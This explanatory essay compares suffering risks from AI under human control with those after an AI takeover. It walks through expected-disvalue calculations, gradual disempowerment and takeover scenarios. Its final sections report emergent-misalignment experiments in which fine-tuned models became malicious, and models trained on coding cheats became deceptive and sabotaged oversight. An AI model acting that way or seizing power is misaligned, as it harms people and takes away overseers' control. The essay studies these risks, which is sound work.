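# Suffering risks from AI under human control and after an AI takeover: how researchers estimate and compare them

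## What suffering risks, human control and AI takeover mean

Suffering risks (s-risks) are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale. The few researchers who study them focus mostly on artificial intelligence, because a sufficiently advanced AI could determine what happens to enormous numbers of minds, on Earth and beyond. They think some futures would be worse than human extinction, which most writing on the dangers of AI treats as the worst case. This leads them to ask whether human or AI control would be better for avoiding vast suffering, and how sure anyone can be of the answer.

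Tomasik (2014), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, left open whether controlled or uncontrolled AIs would create more suffering. An AI that killed every living thing on Earth would end all suffering there, but it would probably go on to build digital minds, programs that may be able to have experiences, to do its work and run its experiments. Humans who stayed in control would build such minds too. They might do so more humanely, but some humans are sadists, and many more might want simulated worlds in which creatures get hurt. Tomasik gave numerical estimates for both futures, but called them made-up and warned of "huge error bars". Other published estimates are also largely personal judgements.

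Suffering risks could be vast in scale because colonizing space could create enormous numbers of minds. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) cites published estimates that a single star could support 10²⁵ minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Much of this depends on whether digital minds can suffer, which philosophers dispute.

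### How the definition of an s-risk changed

The term goes back to Tomasik's *Risks of astronomical future suffering* (2011), which other bibliographies date to 2013 or 2019. Tomasik thought colonizing space would probably increase total suffering. But he advised against opposing it, because many people care about humanity spreading into space, and recommended working to make an intergalactic future good if it happens.

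Sotala and Gloor define an s-risk as a risk whose bad outcome would be terrible suffering for astronomical numbers of minds, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". The wiki entry by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, uses the same wording. Because this threshold is fixed by Earth's past, a civilization spread over many galaxies could exceed it if only a tiny fraction of its population suffered, even if nearly everyone else was doing very well.

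The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016, last edited in 2019), an essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, uses a different test. It defines an s-risk as a risk of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering. Only "action-relevant" suffering counts in this comparison, because the suffering that people can influence may turn out to be tiny beside the suffering that they can't. A catalogue entry for Althaus and Gloor (2019) still has an older abstract of the essay, which uses the phrase "astronomical quantities of suffering".

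Gloor and his colleagues at the Center changed the wording for two reasons. First, under the old wording an outcome could count as an s-risk without being a plausible practical priority for anyone, even people who care about reducing suffering above all else, and this risked making s-risks in general look unimportant. Second, readers kept telling them that the old wording had an off-putting implication. A galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally get headaches would count as an s-risk, because enough headaches would add up to more suffering than the old threshold. This suggested that somebody wanted to prevent the whole utopia, though nobody at the Center did.

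The new wording creates its own problem, because two people can agree on every fact about an event and still disagree on whether it is an s-risk. An event that would cause a hundred times as much suffering as Earth's entire past is an s-risk under the old definition, whoever is judging. Under the new one, a pessimist who already expects future suffering to be a million times that of Earth's past can dismiss the event as negligible, while an optimist who expects two hundred times must take it seriously. This is one reason published probabilities are hard to compare.

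Some s-risks are not existential risks. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risks as risks that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The wiki entry classes s-risks among them, but Althaus and Gloor offer the counterexample of an event that creates 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future that already holds 10³⁵ happy ones. Only about one being in ten billion would be unhappy, so the event would barely reduce the civilization's potential, but its victims would far outnumber the people alive today.

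### Kinds of outcome and kinds of cause

Sotala and Gloor distinguish three kinds of outcome by how the suffering compares with everything else in the world. In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, only a fraction of the population suffers terribly, but the population is so large that their suffering exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history. In a *net suffering outcome*, at some point in time more people have lives filled mostly with suffering than with happiness. In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, this is true of all the people who will ever live, taken together, so no later period of happiness makes up for the suffering.

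The differences matter because moral views disagree about which of these outcomes could be acceptable. A classical utilitarian, who adds happiness and subtracts suffering, might accept a dreadful century for the sake of a much longer happy era but would reject the pan-generational outcome under any circumstances. Someone who thinks that no amount of happiness can make up for torture would object even to the astronomical outcome. A weakness of the scheme is that its two net categories ignore intensity, since they count each mostly happy life as +1 and each mostly unhappy one as −1. By this count, a world where a tenth of the people are in agony and the rest are mildly content is not a net suffering outcome, although many people would say that its suffering outweighs its happiness.

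The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* classifies suffering risks by cause, using a typology from the researcher Tobias Baumann. Suffering is incidental when it is a side effect of an agent pursuing another goal. In factory farming, for example, animals suffer because farmers want to produce meat cheaply. Future examples might include digital workers whose distress nobody tries to remove, or scientific simulations detailed enough to contain creatures that feel pain. Suffering is agential when someone causes it on purpose, out of sadism or revenge, or to carry out a threat.

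Suffering counts as agential only if someone intends it, so suffering that is merely foreseen is incidental. A slaveholder who knows that his slaves suffer, but would be just as happy with machines, causes most of that suffering incidentally. An AI that hurts minds to make a rival give in causes suffering agentially, even if it would have preferred a deal. Baumann's typology also includes natural s-risks, such as wild animals suffering on planets that no civilization has touched. Nobody causes these, but whoever controls the future decides whether to do anything about them.

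Both incidental and agential suffering could occur under humans or under AIs, so this distinction isn't enough to determine whether human control or AI takeover is worse. Dividing s-risks by their source is more relevant to that question. Some are directly AI-related, meaning that they arise from the goals or decision-making of AI systems, for instance a system that almost shares human values but has a disastrous error in them. Others would arise because future people care too little about minds unlike their own. Campaigns to widen people's moral concern address this second source, but they can have a lasting effect only if humans keep control, because the kindness of human culture would make little difference after a takeover by an AI with other goals.

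### Who holds power

Human control is a future in which humans, many or few, decide what the most powerful AI systems do. They may decide badly, so human control doesn't guarantee safety from s-risks. Similarly, according to the Center's guide, solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what humans intend, seems neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks from AI. It isn't sufficient because people may intend cruel things, or may have no particular intentions about digital minds and let them suffer. It may not be necessary because steering an AI away from the worst behaviour could be easier than giving it the right goals.

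Human takeover is a special case of human control in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize decisive power. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, which he labels a rough research note, Davidson (2025) argues that human takeover is plausibly worse than AI takeover. His wider work on coups covers the seizure of a single country as well as of the world. This distinction may matter little for s-risks, because a coup in the country that leads in AI could amount to both.

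AI takeover is a future in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans can no longer correct them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in doing so. This definition excludes human coups and a world that has merely become too complex for people to steer. The paper's account of what humans would lose is useful for studying suffering risks because "disempowerment" covers several losses that can occur separately.

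Bales defines domination as illegitimate power over others. A basketball coach has power over the team but doesn't dominate the players, because they have agreed to it and it serves them. An AI that directed human labour for its own ends probably would dominate people. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. Disenfranchisement is the human species' loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilization. Bales counts both democratic consultation and the whims of a single human dictator as human influence.

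Disenfranchisement is the loss that matters most for s-risks, because it determines who chooses how many digital minds to build and for what purpose. It can also happen without the other two losses. Bales points out that AI systems would have reason to dominate people only within a certain range of ability. Systems below that range couldn't do it, and systems above it would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human resistance. An AI above that range might let people live comfortably on Earth while it used the rest of the galaxy as it liked. People would notice little wrong, and any suffering would happen away from Earth.

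Bales's definition also places human takeover under human control rather than AI takeover. Under a dictator armed with AI, almost everyone would be dominated and many might be incapacitated, but humanity would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because a human would still hold power. Most people might find this no better than rule by machines. The distinction still matters for estimates of suffering, because a dictator would have human motives, including spite and pity, and an AI may have neither.

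Bales assumes for his argument that AI systems will gain great power and will not care about human flourishing. He doesn't try to prove either assumption, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably. A takeover by an AI with kind values is possible in principle, so anyone estimating the suffering after an AI takeover needs some view of the AI's values.

Some futures have features of both human control and AI takeover. In one of the disaster scenarios Sotala and Gloor describe, the creators of the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens inside. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee that some owners would use their territory for widespread cruelty. Humans would give the order and commit the cruelty, but if nobody could revoke the order, an AI that humans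 can't correct would be protecting the torturers from interference.

### Losing control without a coup

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humans could permanently lose control even if no single event marks the takeover and no AI systems plot to seize power.

Some researchers argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do for two reasons. People influence these systems openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people in order to function, which gives people much of their influence without anyone noticing. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. A government funded by its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy and educated. If AI does the work more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff and human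 oversight lose to those that don't. Wages shrink, and human demand has less influence on what the economy produces. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to listen to its voters.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people saw this coming, they might not be able to vote to stop it, because the pressures spill over from one part of society to another. Companies that gain from replacing workers can spend the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion, which weakens political protection for human income. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because every system could do what its owner asked while humanity as a whole lost control. In the milder result, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich in absolute terms but have almost no say in where the economy goes. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford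 land, energy and food. Co-author David Duvenaud discusses similar ideas in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover with David Duvenaud*, including how property rights could erode, which would take away the shares and savings that might otherwise replace wages.

This argument is about incentives, and the fact that workers have long adapted to new machines counts against it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left the rest to people, while AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. Their paper can't settle the empirical question of whether this will happen fast enough, and with little enough redistribution, to bear the argument out. Still, the mechanism is plausible enough that definitions shouldn't exclude it. Tomasik sketched much the same path, in which machines become trading partners, then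 put humans out of business, then gain political power and control the world.

Bales's definition excludes such a future because nothing seizes power. The broader definition includes it once humans can no longer reverse course, though no one may be able to identify when that happened. Kulveit and colleagues say little about suffering. They describe an economy devoted to vast computing projects with no relevance to people. The open question for s-risks is whether anything inside those computations can feel.

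### Who works on the question

The field is small. The Center on Long-Term Risk, formerly called the Foundational Research Institute, published Tomasik's essays, and Sotala and Gloor wrote their paper there. The Center for Reducing Suffering puts more weight on values and politics. The Effective Altruism Forum's *S-risk* page lists Baumann's 2017 introduction to the subject under the center's name. Forethought, where Davidson works, came to the comparison from studying AI-enabled coups. It judges the two kinds of takeover by human moral standards in general, which include suffering among other concerns.

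Far more people have discussed the comparison than have published on it. In the comments on the forum version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, someone formerly at the Center on Long-Term Risk recalls that people there often discussed the question. The commenter also recalls that various people on the forum had concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation, though "better" need not mean "with less suffering".

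The same few researchers produced much of the work discussed below, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be. Many of them also came to s-risks by first asking which futures would be worst by their own values, and only then how likely those futures were. People who look for terrible scenarios are liable to overestimate how likely the ones they find are. Althaus and Gloor worry about the opposite bias, that most people avoid thinking about suffering on this scale and so underestimate its probability.

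## How expected disvalue is calculated across the two outcomes

To compare human control with AI takeover, researchers have to guess how likely each outcome is and how much suffering it would contain. Multiplying the two guesses for each outcome and adding up the results gives the total expected disvalue:

total expected disvalue = P(takeover) × D(takeover) + P(control) × D(control)

P(takeover) is the probability of an AI takeover, and D(takeover) is the expected amount of suffering if one happens. P(control) and D(control) are the same quantities for human control. Each D is a conditional estimate, so researchers estimate D(takeover) by assuming a takeover happens, regardless of how likely it is.

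Each D is a sum over sources of suffering, such as painful experiments on digital minds or a sadist with a powerful computer. Each source contributes its probability in that outcome, times its scale (how many minds suffer, and for how long), times its intensity (how bad the suffering is for each mind). If there is a one in ten chance that an AI in power would experiment on a billion minds for a year, at an intensity rated 5, the experiments add 0.1 × 1 billion mind-years × 5, or 500 million units.

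The two-branch formula leaves out some futures, such as those in which humanity dies out before anyone builds powerful AI. These need a third term unless the estimator assumes they won't happen. D(takeover) is also an average over different kinds of AI, weighted by how likely each kind is. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* divides AI-driven suffering risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled misaligned AI, and uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values. Human misuse belongs under control and the other two under takeover, but an AI with flawed values might treat digital minds very differently from one that is indifferent to them.

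### Why the likelier outcome need not contribute more

Someone can think takeover likely and still expect most future suffering to come from human control. Suppose takeover has a probability of 80% and a disvalue of 10, while control has a probability of 20% and a disvalue of 100. Multiplying probability by disvalue gives an expected disvalue of 8 for takeover and 20 for control. An unlikely takeover can also account for most of the expected suffering. If takeover has a probability of 10% but is fifty times as bad as control, it contributes more than five times as much expected disvalue.

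Control contributes more expected disvalue than takeover whenever D(control) divided by D(takeover) is greater than the odds of takeover. If the probability of takeover is 80%, the odds are four to one, so control has to be more than four times as bad to contribute more. We therefore can't work out which outcome contributes more from a published probability of takeover alone. The outcome that contributes more also isn't necessarily worse, since it may just be likelier. To find out which is worse, we have to compare D(control) with D(takeover), which also determines whether making takeover less likely would reduce suffering.

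Intensity is the least settled part of D because it has no agreed unit. If the number of minds is simply multiplied by intensity, a trillion minds in mild discomfort (intensity 1) are ten times worse in total than a billion minds in agony (intensity 100). But many people think that badness rises faster than intensity. If it rises with the square of intensity, the agony is ten times worse. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical priority in practice* describes how badness can rise so steeply that no physically possible amount of milder suffering could be worse than a single instance of the most extreme kind. Two people who agree on every fact about both futures could therefore disagree about which has the larger D.

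### Tomasik's made-up figures

Tomasik estimated both sums in arbitrary units, using negative numbers for suffering and positive numbers for suffering prevented. He gave each item a single number, without separating probability, scale and intensity. He called the two outcomes "rogue AI" and "human-inspired AI", and most of his reasoning about the second is about humans who stay in control.

| Item | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
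|---|---|---|
| Suffering subroutines | −20 | −30 |
| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Expanding the amount of physics | −100 | −70 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | – | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
| Simulations of nature | – | −3 |
| Preserved wild nature | – | −0.2 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
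| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

Tomasik gives no totals, but the items add up to −210 for the rogue AI and −228.2 for the human-inspired one, so the expected disvalue is about 9% greater under human control.

Suffering subroutines are parts of larger computations that may themselves suffer. Tomasik expects human empathy to produce more humane algorithms, but he still assigns more expected disvalue to these subroutines under human control than after an AI takeover, because human values are complicated and may take more sentient processes to satisfy. Many human values also require continual computation. For example, a simulated happy life has to keep running, while a paperclip can sit on a planet for a long time without any further computation.

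For experiments, by contrast, empathy favours human control. A rogue AI would study physics, ecosystems and possible minds without any digital equivalent of anaesthesia, while humans might try to limit the pain, as some now do in animal research. Tomasik expects many detailed simulations in either case, because simpler models may be unable to predict complex systems such as brains.

The −10 for strange projects has a question mark in the original. Tomasik imagines an AI that spends all its resources finding out whether some button would give it astronomically more of what it wants. Most such projects would cause little suffering, but a few might involve enormous numbers of painful simulations.

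Expanding the amount of physics means making the multiverse larger or longer-lived, or getting more computation out of it. Nobody knows whether this is possible. Tomasik assigns it −100 under a rogue AI, as an average over unlikely possibilities. He assigns it −70 under human control, because humans would probably want to expand the multiverse too, but some might object to re-creating the Holocaust in new parts of it.

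The largest item under human control is simulations that people value for their own sake. These might include violent video games with conscious monsters, or a virtual party where spiders on the ceiling eat insects that can feel being eaten. Tomasik doesn't think most such simulations would contain intense suffering, but he chose −100 because there might be very many of them and some might be horrific. He gave sadists −15. The two nature items cover environmentalists who insist on preserving or simulating ecosystems, including the animals' suffering.

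The +50 stands for ways to reduce suffering that nobody can imagine yet. The estimate for the rogue AI includes no such amount, presumably because the AI wouldn't look for ways to reduce suffering.

### How easily the result changes

The two totals differ by only 18.2 units, and several individual items are much larger. If the simulations that people value count for −80 instead of −100, the human total becomes −208.2, and takeover is then the slightly worse outcome. The table below shows the effects of some larger changes.

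| Change to the figures | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −210 | −228.2 | Human-inspired AI |
| Leave out expanding physics | −110 | −158.2 | Human-inspired AI |
| The rogue AI wants to minimise something | −60 | −228.2 | Human-inspired AI |
| Leave out unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | −210 | −278.2 | Human-inspired AI |
| Double both physics items | −310 | −298.2 | Rogue AI |
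| Halve the simulations that people value | −210 | −178.2 | Rogue AI |

The minimising AI is Tomasik's own variation. An AI with the goal of eliminating cancer, for example, would have reason to shrink the multiverse, because a smaller one would contain less cancer. He suggests replacing the −100 for physics with something like +50, because he assumes that expanding the multiverse is twice as easy as shrinking it. He guesses that minimisers are less common than maximisers but doesn't know by how much, and a sophisticated AI would plausibly have goals of both kinds. If one rogue AI in five were a pure minimiser, the average for takeover would be −180.

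Tomasik's two lists omit some of the risks he worried about. He discusses near misses, in which an AI gets human values almost right and causes immense suffering, but he gives them no number. If the AI then escapes human control, a near miss belongs in the takeover branch. Suppose that one takeover in a hundred is a near miss. It would have to score about −2,030, roughly ten times as bad as the ordinary rogue AI, for the average takeover to be as bad as human control. The lists also have no item for wars or threats between powerful AI systems. An extra item of about 18 units under takeover would reverse the result.

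Subroutines and experiments, which have the closest parallels in existing practice, barely affect the comparison, since together they total −100 for the rogue AI and −90 for the human-inspired one. Which outcome is worse in the estimate therefore depends on guesses about how many simulations people would want, whether anyone can expand the multiverse, and how much good future discoveries would do. Later in the essay, Tomasik writes that controlled AI "seems more likely good than bad", but warns that it may turn out to increase expected suffering. Both can be true, since control could be better in most cases and still worse on average.

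### Whether digital minds can suffer

Nearly every item in Tomasik's lists involves digital minds. An estimator who is unsure whether such minds can suffer could multiply the disvalue of these items by the probability that they can.

Doubt about whether digital minds can suffer changes the total far more than it changes the comparison. Suppose all the suffering in Tomasik's figures is digital, and the figures assume that digital minds can suffer. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that they can would reduce 210 to 21 and 228.2 to 22.82, but human control would still be about 9% worse. People who disagree about digital consciousness can therefore disagree greatly about how much s-risks matter and still agree about which outcome is worse.

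The factor cancels only partly, because some suffering would be biological. If digital minds can't suffer, an AI that kills every animal on Earth and covers the galaxy in machines would leave little or no suffering behind. Humans in control might keep wild animals and even spread them to other planets. In futures without digital suffering, human control would therefore probably lead to more suffering than an AI takeover, though much less than there could be if digital minds can suffer.

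The two outcomes might also contain different kinds of minds. Tomasik thinks it plausible that helper robots would feel something like stress or fear if their algorithms for avoiding danger resembled those of animals. But he suspects that a paperclip factory, once set up, could run mostly on simple, inflexible processes. He quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider, who suggests that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, because humans use consciousness for novel tasks that need attention, and little would be novel to a superintelligence. Tomasik disagrees with part of her argument but is sympathetic to it overall. Human-controlled futures might contain far more novelty, and therefore far more minds that can feel.

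Someone persuaded by this might think there is a 60% probability that the minds humans would create could suffer, but only a 20% probability for those in a rogue AI's machinery. Applying these probabilities to all of Tomasik's figures gives totals of about −137 for human control and −42 for takeover. The totals previously differed by 9% and now differ by a factor of more than three, although neither list has changed. Estimators therefore need to say which kinds of minds they mean when they give a probability of digital suffering.

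### Why rare extreme outcomes can dominate the average

An expected value is an average, and a few extreme cases can determine an average almost entirely. Suppose 98% of AI takeovers would cause one unit of suffering each, and the other 2% would cause 10,000 each. The median takeover would cause one unit, but the average would be about 201. If human control always caused 50 units, its median would be 50 times that of takeover, but its average would be only about a quarter as large. D(takeover) could therefore be large even if a typical takeover would involve hardly any suffering.

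Baumann's *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* (2021) defines expected suffering as the integral of the amount of suffering over all possible futures, weighted by their probability. Baumann then works out what share of expected suffering the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of futures account for. By one of his suggested thresholds, extreme outcomes dominate if the worst 1% account for more than half.

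Baumann thinks it plausible to model future suffering as the product of many independent factors, such as how much powerful actors cooperate and which values prevail. Such products tend towards a lognormal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are enormous. The parameter σ measures how spread out the values are. Baumann uses the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 to 1, and suggests that extreme outcomes dominate at about 0.75 or above. The table gives his Gini coefficients for σ = 1 and σ = 2. The other figures follow from the lognormal distribution.

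| σ | Gini coefficient | Average divided by median | Share from the worst 1% | Share from the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 1.6 | 9% | 39% |
| 2 | 0.84 | 7.4 | 37% | 76% |
| 3 | 0.97 | 90 | 75% | 96% |

Nobody knows σ for future suffering. Baumann doubts that the range is much wider than for other disasters, and he isn't sure that it spans more than six orders of magnitude (a factor of a million). But even that range could be enough for the extremes to dominate expected suffering. If it covers the middle 95% of futures, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1% account for nearly nine tenths of expected suffering. If it covers nearly all futures, extending four σ on either side of the middle, σ is about 1.7 and the worst 1% account for a little over a quarter.

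Baumann reaches a moderate conclusion. One argument for dominance is that most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with what is physically possible, which leaves a lot of room for extremes. Another is that war deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few wars account for a large part of the total. One argument against dominance is that the suffering humans cause today seems to have several large sources. Industrial fishing and insect farming may be comparable to factory farming, which is often named as by far the biggest. Baumann also thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out large-scale threats, one of the main proposed routes to an extreme outcome.

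The answer also depends on which uncertainties the distribution includes. Uncertainty about how large the universe is, or whether we live in a simulation, could by itself make the range of possible suffering enormous. Baumann prefers to compare the states that civilization might reach by their expected suffering, averaged over such uncertainties. He finds that extreme outcomes are less likely to dominate under this approach. Tomasik's physics items, which make up nearly half of the rogue AI's total, depend heavily on the kind of uncertainty that Baumann averages over.

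Even if the worst futures account for most expected suffering, they need not resemble each other. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* compares them to the richest 1% of Americans, who owned 35% of the country's wealth in 2007 but made their money in many different industries. Similarly, the worst 1% of futures could include takeovers by several kinds of AI and several kinds of human tyranny. Studying one terrible takeover scenario therefore doesn't show whether AI takeover or human control accounts for more of the extreme suffering.

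Expected disvalue is by definition an average, and one could object that averages are a poor guide when the guesses behind them are so uncertain. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates argues that "means are misleading" when conditional probabilities are uncertain over several orders of magnitude. Bates is writing about the risk of an AI catastrophe, not suffering, and thinks it more likely than not that we live in a world where that risk is below 3%. This is a reasonable way to describe the world we probably live in, but replacing the average with the typical case would leave out the futures that s-risk researchers worry about most.

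A more serious difficulty is that the expected value might be infinite or undefined, as it is for some heavy-tailed distributions. If the suffering in either branch followed such a distribution, the formula would give no usable answer. Wilkinson's *The unexpected value of the future* discusses a general version of this problem, in which expected value theory leaves us unable to compare any of the options we ever have in practice. He finds this absurd, but he thinks it is hard to avoid without giving up either the view that lives matter equally whenever they are lived or the view that outcomes rank by their total value. A risk-sensitive theory might avoid the problem, but the comparison between human control and AI takeover would then depend partly on the attitude to risk built into the theory.

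## Sources of suffering after an AI takeover

An AI that seized power would probably not aim to cause suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide points out that most goals an agent could have are indifferent to suffering, so most failures to align an AI would not make it value suffering for its own sake. But an indifferent AI would also have no reason to avoid suffering, so it would create minds that suffer if that were the most efficient way to reach its goal.

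### Workers that can suffer

An AI running industry across many planets would need smaller systems to do the work, such as robots that repair machines and programs that plan deliveries. Sotala and Gloor argue that some of these systems might feel pain. Pain evolved to guide animals' behaviour, which suggests that it may be the simplest mechanism for doing so. An AI looking for an efficient way to control its workers might use it too.

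Humans in that position might feel sorry for the workers. But human empathy comes from things like raising children and depending on other people's goodwill, which wouldn't apply to a single all-powerful AI.

The workers might also have few good experiences to make up for the bad ones. Sotala and Gloor draw on the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific reactions, as fear prompts flight, while positive emotions encourage open-ended activities like play, through which people gain skills, friends and other resources. An AI would benefit from workers that reacted to danger but would have little use for workers that made friends or acquired property, so it might make them able to feel fear but not joy.

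This reasoning extends a theory about human emotions to minds that an AI would design from scratch, which could work differently. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds driven by "gradients of bliss", which would feel less good when something went wrong but would never feel bad. An indifferent AI would have no moral reason to choose this design, but would use it if the design worked better. Removing physical pain might not be enough to prevent suffering. Tomasik imagines a robot whose fear the AI has switched off for battle. The robot might still be greatly distressed at losing its head, because it could no longer serve the AI's goals.

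The number of worker programs that would suffer depends on what suffering requires. If very simple algorithms can suffer, an AI that ignored suffering would accidentally create huge numbers of suffering minds. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, a possibility that Sotala and Gloor take from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, most worker programs might lack one.

An AI that has some concern for suffering might still cause it. Bostrom estimated that every second of delay in colonizing space means losing 10¹⁴ potential lives. A classical utilitarian AI that took this figure literally might send out robots that suffer rather than wait to design ones that don't.

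### Experiments and simulated minds

An AI pursuing goals across space would also need knowledge, and some of its most useful experiments might involve minds. It might simulate people to study human psychology, then delete them. It might simulate the evolution of life on many planets to estimate how likely it was to meet other civilizations. A faithful simulation of evolution would include hunger, disease and predators, and removing the pain they cause would make the results less accurate.

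The argument that such simulations would need to be detailed rests on what the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Astronomers can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead without working through every day in between. An irreducible process has no such shortcut, so the only way to find out what it does is to run it step by step. If brains and ecosystems are irreducible, even a superintelligence couldn't replace them with a formula. It would have to simulate them many times, because small differences can change the outcome.

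Tomasik makes this argument but also gives reasons to doubt that the simulations would be very detailed. Simulating how one protein folds takes a supercomputer with vastly more atoms than the protein, and the simulation still runs far more slowly than real folding. A computer that simulated a planet in full physical detail would probably have to be at least as large as the planet. An AI would therefore have to simplify, as ecologists already do with some success. It might also learn what it needed from broad factors such as climate and geography, or grow real organisms in laboratories.

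Irreducibility rules out shortcuts to the exact outcome, but an AI might want only rough probabilities and so leave out some details. The amount of suffering would then depend on which details it left out. A simulation that represents a herd of deer as a single number contains no deer that could suffer, but one that omits the chemistry and still models each deer's brain might contain as much suffering as a real forest.

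Simulations also use resources, and how much an AI would devote to them depends on its goal. If the goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, every simulation leaves fewer resources for paperclips, whereas an AI that only has to protect a single paperclip has no other use for a galaxy's resources and could devote nearly all of them to simulating possible threats. An AI with a limited goal could therefore cause more suffering than one trying to produce as much as possible.

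### Expansion into space

Tomasik expects almost any sufficiently advanced AI to colonize space, if only to build supercomputers and learn more. Even an AI that cared only about its own reward signal might do so to defend itself against aliens, or to find out before the stars burned out whether physics allowed it more reward. A possible exception is an AI that accepts any plan with, say, a 95% chance of success. It might stop at a simple plan, but it might also settle on one that uses the resources of a whole galaxy.

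Expansion multiplies the suffering of workers and experimental subjects by the number of places where the AI needs them, but it doesn't add a new kind of suffering. It could also end some suffering, because an AI that mined planets for raw materials would kill any wild animals living on them.

### Why such a future might contain little suffering

Tomasik himself counters that most of an AI's industry might hardly need minds. Building paperclip factories on planets with different conditions would take adaptive intelligence, but afterwards a fixed process could do nearly everything, and nothing in the factories would go hungry or fight. A few intelligent robots could supervise, and simple nanotechnology might make even the factories unnecessary. Schneider goes further, suggesting that a superintelligence might do without consciousness, much as an experienced driver on a familiar road no longer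 has to think about the route.

Tomasik doubts one of her examples, in which a superintelligence searches vast databases without consciousness. He thinks this search could resemble the way a conscious human brain draws on many of its regions to answer a question. More importantly, her argument covers the superintelligence but not the creatures it might simulate. A simulated mouse would still face situations that were new to it, such as its first encounter with an owl, however much the AI already knew about mice.

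The factory argument also concerns the share of an AI's resources that would go to minds, but even a tiny share could support an enormous number of them. Tomasik himself expects a paperclip maximizer to devote at least a few planets' worth of computing to science and strategy. If a star could support 10²⁵ minds and an AI used a millionth of that capacity for research involving conscious minds, there would be 10¹⁹ of them, more than a billion times the number of people alive today.

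Researchers who expect little total suffering have to assume that production becomes routine, that the remaining research needs almost no conscious minds, and that the AI's final goal is something inert like paperclips. A goal that itself consists of complex computation might require minds forever. Expecting a great deal of suffering requires assuming that the most efficient designs for workers or simulations happen to include it, and that the AI keeps using them long after it has built its factories. There is little evidence for either set of assumptions. The case for little suffering seems stronger for production than for research.

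### Could a misaligned AI be cruel?

Developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, so the claim that most possible goals are indifferent to suffering is little help in predicting which goals an AI will have. Developers train language models on human writing, which contains many characters who enjoy hurting others. Since 2025, experiments on *emergent misalignment* have shown that a small amount of further training can make a model behave like one of these characters.

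Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 with OpenAI's model GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a small, specialized dataset) using 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws and no warning about them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice.

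Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to bad advice on subjects including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on the correct answers did no harm, but training it on either kind of wrong answer made it broadly misaligned, with a slightly stronger effect from the subtly wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

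Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and receives a score for each. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for wrong answers. A score carries far less information than a worked example, so they inferred that training easily produces general malice, perhaps because the model already contained some representation of it. In their written reasoning, the retrained models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

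The effect has limits. When Wang and colleagues trained models that cheated on real coding tasks, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly malicious. In their tests with text written by humans, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Where the malice comes from

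Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. This tool breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They narrowed 2.1 million features down to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

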